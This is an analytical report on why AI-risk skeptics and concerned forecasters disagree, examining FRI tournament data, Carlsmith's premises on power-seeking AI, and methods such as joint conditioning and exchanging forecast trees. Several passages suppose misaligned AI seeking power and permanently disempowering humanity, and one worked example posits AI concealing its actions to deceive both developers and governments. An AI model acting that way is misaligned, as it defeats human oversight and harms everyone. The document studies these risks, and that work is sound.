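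The dependence test requires, for each premise, a forecast made on the assumption that it is false, and the project collected few of those. In some cases, though, the skeptics' own probabilities limit how much a premise could affect their forecasts.

### "Powerful AI won't arrive"

Doubt that powerful AI will arrive is the easiest premise to rule out. FRI defined *powerful AI* as AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of American economists. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. If a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and the chance of powerful AI at 90%, then to be consistent they can put the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI no higher than about 0.13%.

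In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the superforecasters' median risk estimate rose more than fourfold when they supposed that AGI had arrived by 2070. A consistent forecaster whose estimate rises that much must give AGI by 2070 a probability of less than 25%. But the same forecaster could still expect powerful AI by 2100, because that deadline is thirty years later and the tournament's standard for AGI was higher, roughly the full replacement of human labour.

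Several of the skeptics' arguments depend on the difference between those two standards. They expected a "long tail" of important tasks to still require people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought robots would lag behind software, and that AI might run out of useful text to learn from. Two of them said they would revise their views if AI could learn from sensory data as humans do. The median skeptic saw a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

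Even so, the skeptics' median forecasts imply about a 70% chance that powerful AI will be in wide use by 2100. Assuming that happens could raise a 0.12% forecast of catastrophe to at most 0.17%. If a premise about capability keeps these forecasts low, it must be about something much stronger than powerful AI, such as AI able to overpower humanity.

### "Change is slow"

FRI asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

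This large disagreement over timing could explain the low forecasts. James, one of the skeptics, said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later, because superintelligence would take a long time to arrive, become misaligned, and then kill everyone. But a median date of 2450 shows only that the typical skeptic thinks displacement by 2100 is less likely than not. If that skeptic gives it a 40% chance, assuming it happens can multiply the forecast of catastrophe by at most 2.5. If the chance is 1%, the limit is a factor of 100. Nobody asked for the probability of catastrophe given displacement by 2100, which would have been the natural test.

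The project's question about 15% economic growth by 2070 did involve very fast change. The median skeptic gave such growth a 2% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 43%. Every concerned participant gave it a higher chance than every skeptic did. Yet assuming such growth would hardly have changed the skeptics' forecasts of catastrophe as a group. Ash's forecast would have risen from 0.1% to 0.5%, Dean's would have fallen from 1% to 0.7%, and four others' wouldn't have changed. So two groups can disagree strongly about a premise even when one group's forecasts hardly depend on it.

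However, the test is flawed because its criteria excluded output from AI that humans don't control, as Stella, a concerned participant, pointed out. Participants therefore had to assume both fast change and successful control of AI, and assuming control could cancel the alarm that fast change caused.

In FRI's survey of long-term outcomes, well-being means the average rating, from 0 to 10, that people in the median country give their own lives. That average was about 5.7 when FRI ran the survey.

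| Outcome | Skeptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, humans deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| By 2100, AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| By 2100, AI causes extinction that nobody intended | 0.01% | 3% |
| By 2100, AI halves the population without causing extinction | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100, well-being is below 4, mainly because people misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
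| By 2100, well-being is below 4, mainly for other AI-related reasons | 2.5% | 1% |
| Any of these by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of these between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Any of these between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies that the skeptics see a 30% chance of a very bad outcome within a thousand years and the concerned group a 40% chance. These figures are closer than the groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100, which were 0.12% and 20%. But the two questions differ in both deadline and outcome, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the narrower gap.

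The row for 2100 partly separates the effect of widening the outcome from that of extending the deadline. With the deadline kept at 2100, widening the outcome cuts the ratio between the groups' forecasts from about 170 to under 5, but increases the difference from 20 to 27 percentage points. On the logarithmic scale FRI uses to measure disagreement, widening the outcome halves the gap, and extending the deadline to 3023 then removes about nine-tenths of what is left.

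FRI didn't ask for the probability of extinction alone within a thousand years, so we can't tell how much extending the deadline would have changed the forecasts by itself. That matters because the two groups were worried about different futures. Most of the skeptics' 7.6% comes from futures in which people survive but are miserable, whereas the concerned group's largest fear is extinction. Some skeptics may believe that AI will eventually kill everyone, and others that it never will.

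The totals are also approximate. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, but their median for "none" implies a total of 30%, because medians of separate answers needn't be consistent.

### "Killing everyone is hard"

Skeptics often argued that some people would survive almost anything. Claire pointed to Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people that outsiders can reach only by air or sea. Ike noted that about three-quarters of the people of Papua New Guinea live in rural areas at subsistence level. If only they survived, more than seven million people would remain, seven times the population threshold in FRI's definition of collapse.

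We can see how much this matters by comparing the forecasts of existential catastrophe with the answers to another FRI question, which asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%.

The median skeptic's forecast of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to about 1% if every AI disaster that killed 60% of people within five years also killed the survivors or kept them from ever recovering. Doubt about that last step therefore lowers the skeptics' forecast by a factor of about eight. This estimate is rough, because the two medians may come from different people and a slow extinction might not kill 60% within five years. It also doesn't explain why skeptics think a disaster that large is unlikely.

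That first part accounts for more of the disagreement. The groups differ by a factor of about 170 on existential catastrophe and by a factor of 32 on the death of most people, so physical resilience explains only the remaining factor of five.

The 2022 tournament offers similar evidence. The two groups' medians differed eightfold on extinction from AI, and still nearly sixfold on an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters also relied on resilience more for some threats than for others. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, which covers the same tournament, they put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI. Yet they thought extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Their medians imply that roughly 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction,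 compared with 18% of AI catastrophes. They apparently thought remote islands and Arctic towns would offer less protection from AI than from nuclear war.

The concerned group argued that remote populations offer very little protection. One member, Pascal, imagined an AI that first wins public support for developing the world, so that few people still live in inaccessible places, and keeps excellent records of where those people are. Others thought a superintelligence would find methods that no human could think of.

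### "AI won't want to kill us, or we'll align it"

The skeptics agreed that an AI could have dangerous goals but saw no reason to expect them. Gus suggested that a superintelligence might be just as happy doing pure mathematics. Blake doubted that an entity that understood the universe so well would use its power only to hoard resources. Others thought that systems trained on human data would pick up human values, and that deception and violence are inefficient ways to get things done. The concerned group replied that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from more resources and fewer humans in the way, and that this might be true even if its goals were limited.

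Gus put the chance that a superintelligence would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some skeptics would find even that high. As a rough test of how much this estimate matters, we can replace 15% with certainty and leave the rest of his view unchanged. His forecast then rises by a factor of at most 1/0.15, from 0.5% to 3.3%. His view of AI's goals does matter, but most of the gap between 0.5% and 100% must come from other parts of his view.

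The 2023 project asked participants what they would forecast if researchers found a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030, and the skeptics' median didn't change. Skeptics could have answered this way because they already expected someone to solve the problem or because they thought alignment was irrelevant. A better test would have asked for a forecast supposing that AI arrives and alignment fails, but neither the project nor the conditional-tree study, which asked about aligned AGI, did this.

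A table in an appendix lists seven of ten skeptics as less worried if there were a solution, which could happen without moving the median. But the same table lists every concerned participant as less worried after a war between major powers. That group forecast the opposite, so some rows are probably mislabelled.

Another group of superforecasters came closer to answering the missing question. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had written a report that breaks the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. Good Judgment, a company that runs panels of superforecasters, asked its forecasters to estimate the probability of each premise. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives about 0.2% for catastrophe by 2070. The last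 column below shows how that product changes if we set one premise to 100% and keep the others the same.

| Premise, by 2070 | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Product if granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is feasible to build capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 80% | 65% | 0.26% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 90% | 80% | 0.23% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones | 58% | 40% | 0.36% |
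| Misaligned AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% | 0.84% |
| This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly everyone | 5% | 40% | 4.2% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 0.52% |

The superforecasters, at least, didn't reach a low forecast by assuming that alignment would be easy. They thought alignment was more likely to be difficult than Carlsmith did, even though his overall estimate was higher, at 5%. Raising their probability for that premise to 100% would less than double the product of their probabilities, and raising all of the first three premises to 100% would bring it only to 0.5%.

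The sixth premise, as Carlsmith notes, is largely a question of ethics. The superforecasters thought it more likely than not that humanity's permanent loss of power to AI would not count as an existential catastrophe, so part of their low forecast doesn't depend on what they expect AI to do.

When asked directly, they put the chance that all six premises are true at 1%, five times the product, so the product isn't quite their considered view either. One skeptic in FRI's project worked through the same chain and found a larger gap, getting a result about a hundredth of the direct forecast they had been giving.

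### "We would recover"

The fifth premise produces by far the largest jump in the table, but granting it nearly assumes the conclusion. A more useful question is why the superforecasters put it at 5%. Even supposing that misaligned AI has already sought power and done over a trillion dollars of damage, they see only a 2% chance of existential catastrophe (5% times 40%).

Two exercises described earlier show the same pattern. FRI's median skeptic would raise their forecast only to 1.3% after two deadly AI disasters, and the superforecasters in the conditional-tree study would average about 10% in the worst of their sixteen futures. These three results aren't fully independent, because all or most of the people in each exercise were superforecasters. But they suggest that the typical low forecast would stay low even after a lot of bad news about AI, because the forecaster expects something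 to stop the damage from spreading.

Many skeptics expected governments to clamp down on dangerous AI and developers to add safeguards. James compared humanity to an immune system and said a frightening incident wouldn't necessarily raise his forecast, because it would also provoke a reaction. Other people's alarm also reassured him, since he thought worried researchers were more likely to fix the problem. The concerned group pointed out that governments usually regulate after an accident, and that decades of effort haven't removed the risk of nuclear war.

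It is hard to learn anything from red flags when a forecaster holds a premise like James's. If he expects every red flag to prompt a response, supposing that one occurs will barely change his forecast, even if the forecast depends heavily on the response. The test would be to have him suppose that the response fails. The question about a million deaths combined that failure with the deaths themselves, so it did not test the failure alone.

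Good Judgment's forecasters also gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. That leaves at least 130 years for a catastrophe to happen, but the forecast is still less than a third of the unconditional forecast that FRI's concerned participants gave for 2100. Slow progress can explain some of the low forecasts, but it would be surprising if it explained most of them.

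### "Long arguments are usually wrong"

Some of the disagreement came from general beliefs about the world rather than beliefs about AI. Skeptics tended to think that the world changes slowly, that it is too complicated for theories to predict, and that an outcome requiring many steps is unlikely. Three of them named the number of steps as their main disagreement with the other side. Blake listed earlier fears, from overpopulation to the Y2K computer bug, that had sounded well reasoned but hadn't come true.

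The concerned group started from the opposite assumption, that many things would have to go right for humans to survive alongside something smarter. They noted that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents. Teshi, one of the group, called the two styles "default-success" and "default-failure". Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether extinction or survival was the extraordinary claim.

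A recorded call between Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, shows how this can make cruxes hard to find. Blake said that current safeguards didn't seem sufficient and that he didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how Blake could believe this and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving most of his probability for the countless possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. Wesley then asked why humans should turn out fine in nearly all of those.

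If the moderator was right, Blake's forecast would stay low even if almost any single premise about AI turned out to be false. General distrust of theory lowers the probability of every route to catastrophe at once, as a common-mode defeater would, but it is a rule for weighing evidence rather than a claim about the world. No event in 2030 would show it to be false, and it is hard to say what a forecaster should imagine when asked to suppose that it is false.

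Distrust of theory can't be the only reason skeptics' forecasts are low. Skeptics often said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them where arguments hadn't. Yet if the evaluators found dangerous capabilities, the median skeptic's forecast would rise only to 1%.

### What people say in public

Eleven skeptics are a small sample, but researchers have also looked for the premises behind AI disputes in other ways. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The September 2026 revision divides premises into five types: definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. When a speaker's argument has a gap, the models fill in the premise it seems to need.

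*Why They Disagree* compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in 9,182 pairs and found that the conclusions conflicted in 7,526 of them. For each conflict, it used models to identify *root* disagreements, those that wouldn't disappear if the two speakers settled some other point. On average, 40% of the roots were causal claims, 26% were forecasts, 19% were present facts and 11% were values. The abstract of an earlier version, which used four types of premise, reported no significant disagreement about moral values. In the newer figures, values are a minor but not negligible source of conflict.

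The causal disputes were mostly about whether AI is something people design or something whose behaviour emerges. Optimists said a designed system would lack the drives that make living things dangerous, or that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon. Pessimists said a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, or that technology would advance faster than our ability to oversee it.

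As its example, the study compares two computer scientists, Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The models found three root disagreements. One was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two concerned recovery. They were whether many good AI systems could contain a bad one, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology is any guide to a disaster that allows no second chance. Recovery appears here too, though one pair of speakers is too few to show how common it is.

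These counts show what people argue about, not what their forecasts depend on. Koçak and colleagues collected no probabilities, so a root disagreement could account for a hundredfold difference between forecasts or no difference at all. Two reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which supports the extraction but doesn't show that the models identified the roots correctly. The speakers are also podcast guests chosen by one host, and those who reach optimistic conclusions may not put the risk below 1%.

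Opponents can also describe their differences themselves. In November 2025, the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI will spread gradually like earlier technologies. The two sides say they differ mainly over the speed and scale of change. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect AI to transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating once AI automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that alignment remains unsolved, so here again the more relaxed view doesn't depend on believing otherwise.

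According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also told an interviewer that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That is a useful crux for the pace of AI, although people could disagree about what counts as "fairly general-purpose". We still wouldn't know how far his estimate of catastrophe would move, because a forecaster can expect powerful AI and still think catastrophe is unlikely. In the long-range survey, FRI's skeptics expected powerful AI this century but put the chance of existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand.

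### One premise, or eleven people?

By the end of the project, the eleven skeptics' forecasts ranged from one in a million to 2%, a factor of 20,000. A skeptic who forecasts 2% can't be nearly certain of a premise that rules catastrophe out.

The same evidence would also have changed the skeptics' forecasts by very different amounts. Kim's forecast would have risen 250-fold, from 0.02% to 5%, if evaluators found the three dangerous capabilities. Kim feared an "AGI virus" that nobody could detect or hunt down. The question of whether evaluators would find those capabilities would score about 12% of the maximum value of information for Kim, compared with under 1% for the median skeptic. Flint's forecast would have risen only from 1.1% to 1.3%, and two skeptics wouldn't have changed theirs.

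Skeptics also gave different reasons for changing their forecasts during the project. One became more worried that AI might not care about humans at all. Another raised their forecast after realising that a collapse leading to extinction after 2100 would count, then lowered it after working out that the economic threshold implied the deaths of about 85% of humanity. A third doubled theirs because most other people's were higher.

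Some very low forecasts may not rest on any particular premise. One skeptic started at one in a hundred million, then estimated about a 50% chance of changing their mind within seven years, almost certainly toward a higher number. A consistent forecaster can't expect their forecast to rise on average, so they multiplied it by ten. They later raised it tenfold again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

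On this evidence, the low forecasts depend on several premises, which people combine and weigh differently. The closest to a shared premise is the belief that humanity would contain an AI disaster before it became permanent, though people may reach that belief from separate views about governments, weapons and AI's abilities. Nobody found a single decisive reason common to the group. An individual forecast of one in a million could still rest on one such reason, but FRI never asked the people who gave those forecasts what would move them to 50%.

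## When does questioning one premise at a time mislead?

Even if FRI had asked the skeptics what would move them to 50%, some might not have been able to name any one thing. A forecast can depend entirely on two or three premises together, though none of them seems decisive alone. Asking about one premise at a time won't reveal this, however carefully and honestly people answer.

### Two safeguards where one would do

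Suppose Nadia expects somebody to build a dangerous AI system but trusts two safeguards: developers will notice the danger and refuse to release the system, and if they miss it, governments will shut the system down. She gives each safeguard a 1% chance of failing, independently of the other, and gives catastrophe a 50% chance if both fail. Her forecast is therefore 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005%.

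Suppose a critic convinces the forecaster of just one of two claims: that developers will release anything that sells, or that governments will do nothing. Her forecast rises to only 0.5% in either case, so neither developers' restraint nor government action looks essential. But if she accepts both claims, her forecast rises to 50%.

In the version where premise D blocks every route and Felix is 99.99% sure of it, he forecasts 0.005%, like Nadia, and would also go to 50% without his protection. One question is enough to take him to 50%, because D is a common-mode defeater. An interviewer who asked both of them for a premise whose failure would take them to 50% would find Felix's immediately and might conclude that Nadia didn't have one.

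The interviewer could recognize the problem from some of the scores. Each of Nadia's safeguards has a relative risk of 100 and a POM VOI of about 42%. Catastrophe requires both safeguards to fail, so each failure accounts for all of her risk. The two shares of risk therefore add up to 200%, and we can't treat them as separate parts of the total.

These warnings disappear if Nadia also sees a 1% chance of catastrophe by some unrelated route. Her forecast is then about 1%. Supposing that one safeguard fails raises it only to about 1.5%, and the question of whether that safeguard will fail has a POM VOI of about 0.02%. Supposing that both fail still raises her forecast to just over 50%. Every score that takes one premise at a time would rank the safeguards near the bottom of her list, although her forecast would be fifty times higher without them.

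The same problem arises in other fields that use networks of probabilities. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) warns that varying one input at a time gives a partial and sometimes wrong picture. In its example, a patient takes two tests for a disease. The probability of disease rises steeply as positive results on both tests become more likely, and an analyst who varied only one test would miss how strongly the two interact.

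### Asking about several premises at once

The remedy is *joint conditioning*, which means asking for a forecast that assumes several premises are false together. McCaslin and colleagues point out that without this information, we can't tell whether the effects of two conditions add up, reinforce each other or work against each other. In the version with the unrelated 1% risk, multiplying the two separate relative risks would suggest that Nadia's forecast roughly doubles if both safeguards fail, but the joint question shows that it rises fiftyfold.

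Each added yes-or-no question doubles the number of estimates that joint conditioning requires. With n questions there are 2ⁿ possible futures, and each needs both a probability and a forecast of catastrophe. The superforecasters who considered sixteen futures in the conditional-tree study had to supply 32 numbers for four questions. Five questions would have required 64 numbers, and ten would have required 2,048. The 33 short questions in FRI's 2023 project define about 8.6 billion futures.

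An interviewer could get much of the benefit with fewer forecasts by first asking the forecaster to suppose that every premise on the list is false. If the forecast hardly moves, the listed premises probably aren't what keeps it low, singly or together, unless some of their effects cancel out. If it jumps, the interviewer can restore the premises one at a time to see which are enough to lower it again. Restoring either of Nadia's safeguards lowers her forecast from 50% to 0.5%, which shows that the safeguards are redundant. Ten premises require 21 forecasts: one with every premise false, ten with a single premise restored, and ten with a single premise false.

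The shortcut can miss a group of three or four premises that matter only in combination. It also requires people to imagine being wrong about ten things at once, and they may have no idea what to expect in such a world.

Interviewers could also let the experts choose which combinations matter. Of the 25 alignment questions from McCaslin and colleagues' interviews, ten combined two or more themes, and eight of those used "and". But two events are less likely to happen together than either is alone. Nadia gives a 0.01% chance to both safeguards failing, so an interviewer who wanted events with at least a 10% chance would not hear about it.

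Even with the joint forecasts, we have to decide how much of the increase to attribute to each safeguard. If Nadia gives up on developers first, her forecast rises by about half a percentage point, and giving up on governments then adds another 49.5 points. In the opposite order, giving up on governments adds the half point and giving up on developers adds the rest. The economist Lloyd Shapley's method averages over all possible orders, which gives each safeguard about 25 points. For Felix, the same method attributes all 50 points to D.

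*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) applies a version of this method to rare failures in engineering. It notes that analysts can read the standard importance measures directly as shares only when the inputs are independent. Shapley's average treats Nadia's safeguards fairly, but in general it needs a forecast for every combination of premises, so it doesn't avoid the work of joint conditioning.

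### Learning that a safeguard has failed, or taking it away

Nadia's forecast also depends on the two failures being independent, a premise that neither safeguard's question covers. Engineers who add backup systems have to check for this independence. *Quantifying Independence Redundancy in Systems* (2023) gives the example of a company that installs several separate programs so that no single fault can stop its work, then finds that all their licences expire on the same day.

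Suppose Omar agrees with Nadia that each safeguard has a 1% chance of failing and that catastrophe is 50% likely if both do. But he thinks there is a 0.5% chance that AI will become good enough at concealing what it is doing to deceive both developers and governments. Otherwise, he thinks each safeguard has about a 0.5% chance of failing, independently of the other. He therefore puts the chance of both failing at about 0.5% and the chance of catastrophe at about 0.25%, fifty times Nadia's forecast.

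If we ask Omar to suppose that the developers' safeguard is gone, he could give two very different answers:

- On the *evidential* reading, he supposes he has learned that a dangerous system got past the developers. There is then about a 50% chance that AI has learned to conceal itself, so the governments' safeguard will probably fail about half the time, and his forecast rises to 25%.
- On the *interventional* reading, he supposes that someone has removed the developers' safeguard and changed nothing else, for instance by abolishing testing before release. This tells him nothing about concealment. Governments still have a 99% chance of succeeding, and his forecast rises only to 0.5%.

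| Forecaster | Forecast now | One protection gone | Both gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felix, whose premise D blocks every route | 0.005% | 50% | he has only one |
| Nadia | 0.005% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Nadia, with a 1% risk from another route | 1% | 1.5% | 50.5% |
| Omar, if someone removes it | 0.25% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Omar, if he learns it has failed | 0.25% | 25% | 50% |

In the dependence test, forecasters were told to suppose a premise false and keep the rest of their view unchanged. That instruction is ambiguous for Omar, who can keep either his confidence in governments, which gives 0.5%, or his beliefs about how the two failures are connected, which gives 25%.

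*Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) distinguishes two similar effects in engineering. Inputs can interact because of how the system works, as when a machine stops only if two parts break. They can also be statistically dependent before they enter the system, as when the same frost cracks both parts. Nadia's safeguards only interact, while Omar's are also statistically dependent.

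The right reading depends on the purpose. Someone choosing warning signs to watch for needs the evidential reading, because they want to know what to conclude if the event happens. VOI is calculated from forecasts of this kind.

A government deciding whether to pass a law needs the interventional reading, which includes the law's consequences but leaves out what people could infer from its passage about the events that led to it. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, ran a workshop that combined scenarios for 2030 with forecasts to identify the actions that would most reduce risk from misaligned AI. News that a strict AI law had passed might alarm people even if the law made everyone safer, so asking how worried they would be on hearing it would be a mistake for that purpose.

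An interviewer looking for the premise on which a forecast depends should ask for both the interventional and the evidential answer. The interventional answer shows how much the forecast depends on that safeguard alone. The evidential answer is a better guide to how wrong the forecast might be, because whatever made Omar wrong about developers could also have made him wrong about governments. A large difference between the answers suggests that the premises share a cause. If the interviewer then asks Omar what else he would conclude from the developers' failure, he will mention concealment. His belief that AI can't conceal itself is much closer to a common-mode defeater than either safeguard is.

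FRI's studies collected only one answer per question. McCaslin and colleagues allowed non-causal links in their trees, and their interviewers didn't ask which links were causal. In the 2023 project, some participants explicitly used the evidential reading. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Wesley, who wrote that catastrophe "seems less likely in worlds where this happens", where "this" is the evaluators' finding. We can't tell from the published forecasts how much of each person's change came from the event's effects and how much from what it would reveal.

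### People who divide the problem differently

Nadia and Omar agree on how likely each safeguard is to fail and on what happens if both do. A questionnaire that asked only for those probabilities would show no disagreement, although their forecasts differ by a factor of fifty. Conditional forecasts would show a difference, since Omar would raise his forecast to 25% on learning that one safeguard had failed, and Nadia would raise hers only to 0.5%. But those answers still wouldn't identify concealment, the idea that explains the difference.

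In the essay on conditional forecasting, Molly describes this kind of disagreement as common. People build their views of the world from different basic concepts, which the essay calls *primitives*. One person may apply a single concept of institutional competence to every crisis, while another judges separately how well governments would handle each one. The first person would find two questions about different crises nearly redundant, while the second would find them equally essential.

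Researchers who give everyone the same list of questions therefore impose one way of dividing up the problem. Molly and Rajashree Agrawal propose that each person first build their own tree. Each person starts with a forecast, asks "why do I think this?", adds the events that would change the forecast, and then asks the same question about those events. Two people then exchange trees, and each puts their own probabilities into the other's tree. They can see whether they disagree about how likely the events are, how much the events matter, or how closely the events are connected.

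To fill in Omar's tree, Nadia would have to estimate how likely AI is to become good enough at concealment to defeat both safeguards, which she may never have considered. If she put that probability at one in ten thousand and kept each safeguard's overall failure rate at 1%, her forecast would double to about 0.01%. If she used Omar's 0.5% instead, her forecast would be fifty times the original. In both cases, the probabilities she had already given would stay the same.

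Molly compares the question with the highest VOI to what climate researchers call the "relevant dominant uncertainty", the known unknown that most limits a forecast. But people often don't regard their hidden premises as unknown, which is the main reason to bring in someone else's tree.

Exchanging trees also has problems. The number of possible trees is unlimited, each pair of people would need a different set of questions, and researchers could no longer rank the answers from a large group on a single scale. A person can also fill in an unfamiliar tree with numbers that mean little to them. The only trial Molly describes is a small tournament at a forecasting conference in 2023, where some people wrote crux questions and others rated them. It didn't test whether exchanging whole trees helps people find the source of a disagreement.

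### Premises that no date will settle

Some premises would be missing from every list of forecasting questions because no event could show them to be false. Only about a quarter of the root disagreements that Koçak and colleagues counted were over forecasts, which have a natural date for checking them. Researchers can turn many causal claims into predictions, but definitions and values are harder to convert. For example, no event by 2070 could settle whether humanity's permanent loss of power to AI would count as an existential catastrophe.

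Question writers sometimes deal with a vague concept by naming a judge. One expert in the conditional-tree study proposed watching for AI that can plan and understands its strategic situation, using Joe Carlsmith's definitions. The finished question was whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such a system existed. This works if everyone accepts the judge's understanding of the concept. It is less useful for a premise about the burden of proof, because someone who rejects the judge's starting point has no reason to accept the verdict.

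The burden of proof was one of the deepest differences between FRI's two groups. We can express it with *odds*, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by its likelihood ratio. Suppose two people agree that everything known about AI multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. One starts at 1 to 10,000, because nothing has ever wiped out humanity, and ends at 1 to 1,000, or about 0.1%. The other starts at 1 to 40, because more capable species often displace others, and ends at 1 to 4, or 20%. These probabilities are close to the two groups' final medians.

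The two people agree about every piece of evidence, so a search for a factual crux would find nothing. If they also agree about the strength of all future evidence, one person's odds will always be 250 times the other's. Enough evidence would bring both close to certainty, but it wouldn't show which of them had started with the right odds.

A heavy burden of proof can also make the skeptics' answers about red flags look less responsive than they are. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found dangerous capabilities, a rise of less than one percentage point that multiplies the odds by about ten. Someone who starts that low can respond strongly to evidence and still have a low forecast. But the burden of proof can't explain the whole difference between the groups. The median concerned participant wouldn't have moved at all on the same finding, so the groups also disagreed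 about what the evidence meant.

An interviewer can at least ask for the starting point separately: "Before considering any arguments specific to AI, how likely would you have thought this, and what are you comparing it with?" People can then check the comparison by counting how many similar past warnings came true. They will still argue about which cases are similar, but that argument is more specific than one about who has the burden of proof, and each side can learn which past cases the other relies on.

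### Do long chains of premises make forecasts too low?

All these methods break a forecast into parts, which some people think is itself misleading. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough stages on the way to it and multiplying their probabilities.

His example is an article from August 2015 in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of about 2%. After Trump had passed four, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two. Prediction markets instead put his chance at 74%, and he won the nomination.

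Yudkowsky identifies three errors people make when they multiply the probabilities of an outcome's stages. When they estimate a later stage, they forget to assume that all the earlier ones have happened, or they assume it but don't adjust their estimate enough. They overlook routes to the outcome that skip some of the stages. They also prefer moderate probabilities, which multiply to a small number. If each of six stages really has a 90% chance, the chance of all six is 53%, but someone who cautiously says 70% for each gets 12%.

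Nadia may have made the first error. If we treat the two failures as stages, she calculates 1% × 1% × 50%. Omar calculates 1% × 50% × 50%, because his estimate for the second stage takes into account that the first safeguard failed. A chain of probabilities requires the evidential reading at every step. A forecaster who switches to the interventional reading will usually get too low a total when the stages tend to fail for the same reasons.

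The standard reply is that the product of the conditional probabilities is correct if each probability is right and every stage is necessary. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post complained that the name makes the method sound like a mistake, and one recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. Silver's article is also only one case, and events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky himself allowed that a low initial forecast might not have been crazy.

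The bias does not always favor skeptics. If we list six things that must go right for humanity to survive, and cautiously give each a 90% chance, the implied probability of catastrophe is 47%. Caution about each step lowers the probability of whichever outcome we describe as needing many steps. Asking for both lists, one for catastrophe and one for survival, would show how much a forecast depends on how the question is framed.

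Another check is to compare the product of the premises' probabilities with a direct forecast. Good Judgment's superforecasters failed this check on Carlsmith's six premises, with a direct forecast five times the product. We can't tell from this which number was better, but we would expect such a gap if they hadn't fully imagined the later stages.

This also affects how much the forecast seems to depend on each premise. The superforecasters gave 5% to the fifth premise, that AI would permanently disempower nearly everyone, which made confidence in recovery look like the main reason for their low forecast. But they were supposed to be assuming that misaligned AI had already sought power and done over a trillion dollars of damage, which should have made them doubt the remaining defences too. If they had said 25%, the product would have matched their direct forecast of 1%, and granting the premise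 would have multiplied that product by four instead of twenty.

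## Can people give conditional forecasts that are reliable enough?

The fivefold gap between the Good Judgment superforecasters' two estimates is larger than many of the effects in the conditional-tree study. The superforecasters in that study rated 15 questions, and their average relative risk was below 3 for 12 of them. Before we draw strong conclusions from such effects, we need to know how much people's answers vary for reasons unrelated to the crux.

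### Forecasts that contradict each other

We can check whether conditional forecasts are consistent without knowing how the future turns out. P(c) × P(U|c) can't exceed P(U), which is also the rule behind the limit on relative risk. Suppose someone puts extinction at 0.1%, gives a crux a 30% chance of resolving positively, and says they would move to 0.5% if it did. The last two answers imply at least a 0.15% chance of extinction, which contradicts the first. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*, and people also make it in the Linda problem.

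McCaslin and colleagues say forecasters "often initially struggled" to give consistent answers, but they don't give a rate. Inexperience can't be the explanation, because the eight superforecasters had strong track records and had just spent weeks on FRI's 2023 project. The software for the main conditional-tree survey prompted people to revise inconsistent answers only once per question, and the team followed up later with anyone whose answers were still inconsistent.

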